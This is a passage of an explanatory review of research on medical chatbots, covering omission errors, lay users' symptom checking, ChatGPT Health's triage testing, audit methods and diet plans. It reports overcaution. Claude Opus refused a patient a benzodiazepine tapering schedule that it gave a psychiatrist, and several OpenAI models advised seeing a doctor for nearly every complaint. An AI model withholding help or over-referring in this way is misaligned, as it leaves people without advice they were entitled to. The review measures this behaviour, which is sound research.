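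Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four tools, so their results don't support a ranking, though the tools' makers advertise one. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's tool ranked first. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026) promotes a lead over OpenEvidence of 0.3 percentage points in the severe-harm rate. Klaus and MacCarthy point out that only medical professionals have access to these tools, so patients can't switch to them.

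Every model scored lower on the reworded cases, even though specialists had confirmed that the changes should not affect the advice. Scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models, and proportionally more for weaker models than for stronger ones. So a model that gives good advice on one description of a problem may leave something out when a person adds an irrelevant detail.

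Having a second model revise the first one's answer can reduce harm. The result depends on which models are used and in what order, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US doctors in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each doctor wrote management plans for six of the cases. They could use internet searches and standard reference works but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and any resource, including AI, for the other two. The same grader scored the 606 plans against the same ratings.

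Doctors' plans scored higher when they had access to AI. Those who used it scored higher than those who had access but didn't, though they may have been more skilled or had easier cases. Doctors with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone. The doctors usually sent GPT-5.4 only one message about a case, and they often left out valuable actions it had suggested. They also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added its good suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the AI's answers.

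As with the surgeons' answers on weight-loss surgery, part of the gap may come from doctors writing less, because the grader counts an obvious step as omitted if the doctor didn't write it down. The study also measured only written plans, so it can't show whether patients would have fared better.

### From doctors' questions to the public's

Klaus and MacCarthy find the results even more alarming for the public, because most people lack the expertise to interpret a chatbot's medical advice. They describe NOHARM as a study of real interactions between physicians and models, but the rates they list come from models answering standard prompts without a doctor involved. Their concern is reasonable for errors of commission, which a doctor is more likely to catch than a layperson, but the rates do not apply directly to questions from the public.

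One reason is that the cases are unusual. Wu and colleagues describe them as generally not urgent but puzzling enough for a primary care doctor to ask a specialist. Most people's questions are simpler, which should make severe errors rarer. Draelos's range of 5% to 13% for unsafe answers is a better guide to everyday questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites it alongside NOHARM. But the doctors' messages contain test results and medical history that a patient might not know to mention.

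The "potential for harm" ratings are also based on the assumption that someone follows the advice exactly and that nobody supplies what it leaves out. Patients cannot take many of the rated actions alone, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. If a chatbot omits a test but sends the person to a doctor, the doctor may order it anyway. The omission could do all the harm the raters feared if the chatbot instead says there is nothing to worry about. No patient was harmed in the study, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm in real care.

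They also argue that the risks of AI advice should be compared with those of the alternative. Every model had a lower rate of potential severe harm than doing nothing, which matters for someone who cannot get an appointment with a specialist. Someone who can see a doctor this week has a better alternative, so the 37% is the wrong comparison for them.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested more directly whether models leave out more when a patient asks than when a doctor does. Gringras, a physician, wrote 22 pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a doctor ask about essentially the same problem. He chose problems where a cautious answer could leave the patient in danger. In one, a patient takes 2 mg of alprazolam (Xanax) three times a day and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

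In all five of its answers, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same problem, the model gave a schedule all five times, while noting that ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

All five models that Gringras could compare left out more for patients than for doctors. On a 0-to-4 scale of omission harm, the average gap was 0.38 points when Claude Opus graded the answers and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. The models were 13.1 percentage points less likely to give patients than doctors critical advice that safety training discourages, such as the dose schedule. The difference was not significant for other critical advice.

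The size of the gap is uncertain. The two versions of each scenario differ in who is asking, in wording and in some clinical details. Results for individual models also varied by grader, and Gemini's scores showed almost no gap for Claude Opus (0.06 points). Because Gringras chose scenarios where caution and usefulness conflict, the results provide little evidence about everyday questions. For problems like the alprazolam case, though, people who judge a model by its answers to doctors may overestimate how complete its advice to patients is.

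## What happened when members of the public used chatbots to assess symptoms

The audits above grade what a chatbot writes. Someone with symptoms also has to decide what to tell the chatbot and which parts of the reply to act on, and a mistake at either point can keep them from getting or following good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the whole process in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants who used a language model chose the right course of action no more often than those who used a search engine or their own knowledge, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

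### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that start at home, from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (a family doctor), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers merged their lists. The scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

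Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the answer on conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

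The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario, and asked the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
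| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 34.5% means odds of 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.93, or a rate of about 48%. The control group's true rate was probably slightly lower, because 34.5% is the upper limit for the model users. The control group was also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the dangerous "red flag" conditions.

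Participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time overall, against 20% for random guessing, with no significant difference between the groups. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 5 to 6 percentage points, so the study rules out a large benefit from using these models but not a small one. All four groups tended to under-triage, or treat cases as less urgent than they were. Even so, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

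The gap of about 60 points between models and people in naming conditions is probably an overestimate. Wrong conditions cost nothing, so a model that lists several has several chances to match the doctors' list, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. Everyone picked exactly one course of action, which makes that comparison fairer. There the gap is about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. (Forced choices like this one later became contentious in tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service.)

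Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Participants did make dangerous choices after using a model, but those who looked things up in the usual way chose about as badly. The study therefore gives no evidence that switching from a search engine to one of these models made people's decisions about care more dangerous.

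### What users left out and what they ignored

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6% of their conversations with participants, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. The participants' own answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine didn't. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though all three details could have suggested gallstones. Because the sample was small, the true share of incomplete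 first messages could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the first participant had left out the most important detail.

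The first reply's advice to go to bed was dangerous even on the facts GPT-4o had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a reason to suspect meningitis, which was also on the doctors' list for this scenario. A doctor would also have asked how the headache began.

Some of the models' errors were not caused by missing symptoms. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused its response on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One British participant got part of a US phone number and a recommendation to call "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

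Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by its tone, one explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. A few steered the conversation well, including one with the kidney stone scenario who corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

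A rough calculation shows how much depended on the last step:

share of users who name a relevant condition ≈ share of conversations in which the model mentions one × share of those users who keep it

Users named a relevant condition in 34.5% of cases and the model mentioned one in 68.6%, so users kept a relevant condition the model had suggested about half the time. The real share is probably lower, because some users will have thought of the condition without the model's help.

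### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite medical exam results as evidence that a model is good at medicine. Bean and colleagues tested the same three models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection of licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it for the matching scenario got the answer right. Exam scores on a topic barely predicted how well users would do on it.

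The exam's design explains much of this. Each question presents the relevant findings, already selected and put in medical language, with a short list of possible answers. The exam therefore leaves out both steps where Bean's participants lost information.

Tests with simulated patients overestimated how well people did, although they should be better than tests without a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. The simulated patients picked the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher than the rates for people. Their results were also far more uniform than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients picked the right course of action or none did.

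The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When choosing a course of action was 10 points easier for simulated patients in one scenario than in another, it was only 2 to 3 points easier for people, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. GPT-4o had instructions to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it probably still mentioned details that a layperson would not recognise as important.

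### Would newer models have changed the result?

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what models can do. But these models could already name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the facts, so greater medical knowledge alone would have changed little. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and users still included only half of those conditions in their answers, about 50% of users would name one, roughly the same as the control group did with a search engine.

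Newer models have more room to improve in recommending a course of action, which older models got wrong in more than 40% of cases even when given the full scenario. They could also help by asking for missing facts and by making one clear recommendation instead of offering several possibilities. But the doctors in the NOHARM study still left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions, so neither a newer model nor medical training is guaranteed to close the gap.

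The Oxford figures have other limitations. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone who actually has the symptoms may describe them better, or may be too frightened to describe them well. The researchers also used the models through an API rather than the consumer apps. The five courses of action followed the structure of the British health service, which may have helped participants who consulted the service's own website.

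A larger trial with newer models could settle some of this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* had 6,360 participants and ran from April to July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency, then consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Unlike the Oxford study, this trial can measure how much each tool changes a person's first guess, and it covers almost five times as many cases. Its registry entry lists it as completed but gives no results.

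### Chatbots that ask the questions

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether a system gets better information if it runs the conversation like a medical interview. They offered SymptomAI, an experimental system, to US users of the Fitbit health app from June 2025 to April 2026. Participants described symptoms they actually had, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the system, all of which used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

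| Version | How it ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| User-led | Let the user decide what to mention |
| Fixed questions | Asked standard medical history questions, whatever the user replied |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground but could skip what was irrelevant |
| Own questions, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of possible causes after each reply |
| Own questions, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

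Two weeks after the conversation, or straight away if they had already seen a health professional, participants could report the diagnosis they had been given. The researchers had 1,228 usable reports and counted SymptomAI as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its top five suggestions.

Each of the four versions that asked questions was more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The two that asked standard history questions were correct in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So asking some questions before answering seems to matter more than which questions the system asks. According to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer chatbots still leave users to decide what to mention.

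The standard questions cover where the symptom is, when it started, how severe it is, what it feels like, whether it comes and goes, what makes it better or worse, and existing health risks. Asking when the headache started, and how quickly, could have changed GPT-4o's advice. Users could volunteer these details or ask a chatbot to request them first, but the study didn't test whether that works as well as a built-in interview.

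Breda and colleagues also conclude that SymptomAI outperforms doctors. For each of 517 conversations, two family doctors read the transcript without SymptomAI's suggestions and each listed five possible diagnoses. A third doctor ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list came first in over half the cases, compared with the one in three expected by chance, and was more likely than the doctors' lists to contain the reported diagnosis. But the doctors had to rely on SymptomAI's questions and could not examine anyone, and only three doctors took part. The comparison shows that the system is good at interpreting a transcript, which is only part of a doctor's job.

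The accuracy figures also call for caution because they cover only about 9% of the people who completed a conversation, and the "correct" answer is the diagnosis as those people remembered or understood it. Some had seen a doctor before the conversation and may have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind. The researchers also left out conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words or gave too little information for any assessment. A chatbot is most likely to fail in those conversations, so the accuracy for everyone who tries such a system is probably lower. In a separate US sample of 1,509 people not recruited through Fitbit, SymptomAI was correct in 72.6% of cases, compared with 77.7% in the main study, so the results don't seem to depend heavily on whether users own a Fitbit.

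SymptomAI addresses only the first of the two losses in the Oxford study. Breda and colleagues scored the system's list of possible causes but did not measure what users concluded from it or whether they sought care in time. A list of five may make the second loss worse, since Bean's participants struggled to choose from about two.

### Higher scores without a patient

The newest diagnostic systems can do far better than the models in the Oxford study when no layperson is involved. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as they ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors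 scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, much of the gain came from better underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

In *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2026), the system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions or orders tests one step at a time. A second program, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case file. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. A third program scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

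This is a harder test than a licensing exam, because the system has to work out what to ask. But the gatekeeper has the complete file, and a person at home may not know that it matters how fast a headache came on. MAI-DxO could also order any test, whereas someone deciding whether to go to hospital has no scan or blood results yet. The doctors in the comparison worked alone, although in practice they would often refer cases this difficult to specialists.

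Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. The study would show whether the system can get the information it needs from real patients, but not whether patients make better decisions after talking to it.

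## ChatGPT Health in emergencies, and the dispute over how it was tested

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can ask health questions and connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but added that doctors had helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. Only a small group of early users had access at first. In July, OpenAI began opening a revised version to adult users in the US. More than 300 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

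Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it under-triaged emergencies in 51.6% of its answers. That figure comes from only two medical conditions, one of which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Critics also objected that the test made ChatGPT Health answer with a letter from A to D.

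### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two forms. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to decide how urgent each of the 60 cases was, and they agreed closely (kappa of 0.90). Half the cases had one correct urgency level, and the rest had two acceptable neighbouring levels, such as C or D for suspected appendicitis.

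Each case had 16 versions, which varied whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. Five team members entered the resulting 960 messages in the ordinary web version, starting a new chat each time. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

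These are the results for the cases with one correct level:

| Correct level | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent ones. For problems that people could monitor at home, it gave over-cautious advice in 95.3% of answers when the message left out measurements such as blood test results, compared with 34.4% when it included them. Most people asking from home have no blood tests to report, so the higher figure is probably closer to their experience.

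### Two conditions behind the 51.6%

The two emergencies were a worsening asthma attack and early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health answered 16 variations of each emergency in each of two forms, giving 64 answers in total. It underestimated the urgency of the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

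The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version of the case that included measurements, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign that breathing was beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the warning sign in some explanations, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. For ketoacidosis, it sometimes named the condition correctly but still advised waiting for an appointment.

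A reviewer for the journal, Nature Medicine, questioned whether so few emergencies could support the main claim. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose. Nadkarni, a senior member of the team, told NPR that the trouble was with cases that have an "element of time" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

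The same reviewer pointed out in the paper's peer-review file that 960 messages don't amount to 960 separate tests if the variations barely affect the answers. The 64 emergency answers fall into four groups of 16, with a correlation of about 0.6 within each group. By the formula used above for NOHARM's reworded cases, they carry roughly as much information as six independent answers, which makes the margin of error on 51.6% almost 40 percentage points. The asthma failure is much more certain, since it recurred in nearly every variation.

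Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), overstated these data. It said the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but the data show under-triage only in half of the answers about two conditions. It also said ChatGPT Health had 40 million daily users, when OpenAI had admitted only a small group. Riddle attributes that number to ChatGPT as a whole.

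### Reassuring relatives and missing suicide warnings

In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers differed from the baseline recommendation when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when nobody had. But only 21 of the 40 changed answers became less urgent, and just 3 of all 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest acceptable level. In urgent cases with one correct level, these comments did not significantly increase under-triage. The study therefore gives little reason to think that mentioning such comments would make ChatGPT Health miss an emergency.

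The suicide warnings were more worrying. ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline below an answer. In one test case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variations that described only symptoms and history, and in none that also included normal test results. When the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared with 41 of 224 answers, or 18%.

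In Mount Sinai's press release, Nadkarni described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning that they appeared more reliably for people in less danger. The counts hardly support this. The banner appeared with 17% of answers when the patient had identified a method (16 of 96) and 20% when the patient had not (25 of 128), and almost all of those 25 came from a single scenario. The researchers were more careful in their reply to the reviewer, where they reported no systematic relationship with severity. An unpredictable warning is still a serious fault, because a user can't take its absence as a sign of low risk. But it doesn't show that the advice above the banner was wrong. In the case about pills, ChatGPT Health recommended the same level of care with and without the banner.

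### Forced letters and free answers

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also said that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and supply more context. Ramaswamy's prompt did not allow this.

The reviewer who questioned the number of emergencies had already raised a similar objection, suggesting that the researchers let ChatGPT Health answer freely and then sort its answers into the four levels. The researchers declined because fixed letters make results easier to reproduce and leave less room for interpretation, but they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real users would describe their symptoms less clearly than a doctor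 would.

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney, tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When GPT-5.2 had to pick a lettered option, it chose the emergency room 4 times. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

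The effect was much smaller across all 17 scenarios in that experiment. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. Models had also written the scenarios, under a doctor's direction, and the asthma case was not Ramaswamy's. On Ramaswamy's prompts, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 variations of the symptom-only asthma case, even though it had to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6, which was right every time on the other asthma case, chose it in only 7 of 16. Forcing a model to answer with a letter can therefore hide a correct recommendation, but the effect depends on the model and the wording of the case.

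An October 2026 version of the paper adds a closer replication. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the 60 original cases, without the variations, and had a model rewrite them in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered in several formats.

| Format | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, emergencies |
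|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free answers scored worse than answers forced into a single letter. In emergencies, every free answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. Ramaswamy's scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders put these answers in C, the same level as advice to wait up to 48 hours. Same-day care is much safer than a two-day wait, but it may still be too slow for someone whose breathing is failing, particularly if the clinic has closed. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient was to check or report. The patient could have supplied that information in a conversation, but each model received only one message.

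These results weaken both sides' arguments. Requiring a letter as the answer can't alone explain ChatGPT Health's asthma failures, because other models did no better on the original emergencies when they answered freely. The researchers' lower-bound argument also looks doubtful, because rewriting the cases in a patient's words improved accuracy even when the answer still had to be a letter. However, the rewrites kept every clinical fact, while participants in the Oxford study often left facts out.

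Fraile Navarro's replication also has limits. The researchers could not use ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and queried general models through APIs instead. Two models graded the free-text answers and disagreed on 11.5% of them. In a sample of 23 cases chosen to be difficult, a doctor's label matched both graders' labels in only 4. Much of that disagreement was about the correct level of care, not what the answer recommended, and the doctor considered 20 of the 23 answers safe.

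The paper also reports a lower error rate for ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged only one of the four emergency cases in their basic form (a white man, with no comment from a relative and no obstacle to care). This figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because the basic form of the asthma case without measurements was the only one of that case's 16 variations that it got right.

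### A wider range of emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) included far more emergencies, with 28 of its 112 psychiatric cases needing immediate assessment. The models under-triaged the emergencies in 23 of 415 answers, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. They also had to choose one of four letters, so a forced choice doesn't inevitably produce an under-triage rate like 51.6%.

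Some of the reasoning behind the misses resembles the asthma answers. The models often identified severe deterioration but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because a classic sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. Their reported confidence was high in all 23 misses. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores didn't predict which of its answers to a given case were right.

Real patients would probably fare worse than the 5.5% suggests, because a model wrote the test messages, which were typically more than 500 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision. The correct level was also debatable in many cases. When the researchers asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases, two clinicians reading the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

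Of the 786 wrong answers in this test, 763 recommended more urgent care than was needed. This is usually the safer mistake, but it can send people to emergency departments for problems that could wait.

### Advice to see a doctor about almost everything

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, measured this opposite error with 45 cases that real people had described in an online community. They put each case to 22 OpenAI models ten times through an API, which produced 9,900 answers, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor, or self-care. Two doctors had determined the right answers.

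The mix of cases reflects what people ask about online, so only two were emergencies. Thirty needed a doctor and 13 needed only self-care. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, one of the minor complaints was a mild stomach upset or diarrhoea that had lasted a day, with no other symptoms.

Self-care cases accounted for 70% of the errors, and nine of the 22 models never recommended self-care for them. The best model on these cases, o4-mini-high, was right 48% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest overall accuracy, at 74%, but a program that answered "see a doctor" to everything would have scored 67% (30 of 45).

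GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode did worse than that simple rule. It got 217 of 450 answers wrong, for an accuracy of 52%, and in 216 of those errors it recommended more urgent care than was needed. It recommended self-care in about 1% of the cases that called for it. These figures imply that it also recommended emergency care in roughly 29% of the answers where an ordinary appointment was enough.

Almost all the models identified both emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to show how safe the models are. Kopka and colleagues also used a forced choice, and their prompt didn't let the models ask questions. Still, a model that recommends a doctor for nearly every complaint does little to help people decide whether they need one. Following such advice takes time and money, and may make people who already worry about their health more anxious.

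Repeating the question sometimes changed the answer. Choosing the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy on self-care cases by an average of 14 percentage points. Kopka and colleagues warn against trying this, because users could persuade themselves not to go to hospital in a real emergency.

### The app and the API

Ramaswamy's team tested the product people use, while Fraile Navarro, Weilnhammer and Kopka used APIs. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and asked GPT-5.3 each one three times through the API, the standard ChatGPT app and ChatGPT Health. They also compared the app and the API using GPT-5.4 with web search.

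The researchers selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent who selects ChatGPT Health to ask about a child may get standard ChatGPT instead.

With GPT-5.3, answers in the app averaged 377 words, compared with 268 through the API, and used more headings and lists. The app asked for more information in 76% of answers, ChatGPT Health in 91% and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the API asked more often than the app (77% against 52%). Researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results because the difference changes with the model.

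To compare content, Pu and colleagues used a measure called Jaccard overlap:

overlap = items found in both answers ÷ items found in either answer

If two answers each mention five tests or diagnoses and share four, they mention six different ones in total, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Answers to the same question vary even within the app, so the overlap between app and API answers is best compared with the overlap between repeated app answers.

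| What the answers contained | Same route, asked again | App against API |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited (GPT-5.4) | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Medical concepts added (GPT-5.3) | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Levels of care mentioned (GPT-5.3) | 69.6% | 66.4% |

The sources differed most between routes. Medical content differed only slightly more between routes than between repeated answers from the same route, and for levels of care the difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT Health's medical content was also nearly indistinguishable from standard ChatGPT's. This similarity matters because early users with access to the separate space had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, according to OpenAI.

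API audits thus indicate fairly well which conditions and treatments a chatbot will mention, but they indicate poorly which sources it will cite or whether it will ask a question before giving advice. They can also miss safeguards built into the app, such as the suicide banner. Pu and colleagues did not grade whether the answers were correct, and an answer can mention the emergency room without recommending it, so their results can't show that the app and the API would be equally safe in an asthma attack.

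They also used fresh chats without the connected records and memory of earlier conversations that OpenAI promotes. Researchers cannot reproduce those features through the API, so Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to provide access to the consumer versions for large-scale testing.

OpenAI has since replaced the model that Ramaswamy tested, a version of GPT-5 mini according to the study log. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, recognises the need for urgent care better than older models did. Doctors who compared answers in OpenAI's own evaluation found that the new model missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than older models or doctors writing without AI. This is evidence of progress, but the evaluation covered health conversations in general, so it can't show whether ChatGPT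 would now send the asthma patient to the emergency room.

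## Diet plans and nutrition advice

Nutrition had the worst ratings of the five topics in Tiller's audit, where the questions called for facts or lists. Many people also want a chatbot to give them a plan with meals and portions that they can follow for weeks. Such a plan can be wrong even if every food in it is healthy, because the portions may add up to too little energy or too little of a nutrient. Researchers therefore grade plans largely by entering each food into nutrition software and comparing the totals with a target.

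### Sixty daily menus for adolescents

Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026), in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity. They invented four 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. The prompts, in Turkish, gave each one's age, sex, height and weight and asked for a three-day weight-loss plan with portions in grams or millilitres. The prompts included no calorie target, because a teenager would be unlikely to give one. The researchers compared the resulting 60 daily menus with a one-day plan that a specialist dietitian had written for each adolescent.

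On average, the chatbots' menus supplied 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's plans. The obese girl, who is 162 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, shows how the dietitian's method works. The formula for the energy a girl of her age uses at rest is 12.2 times her weight in kilograms, plus 746:

12.2 × 80 + 746 = 1,722 kcal

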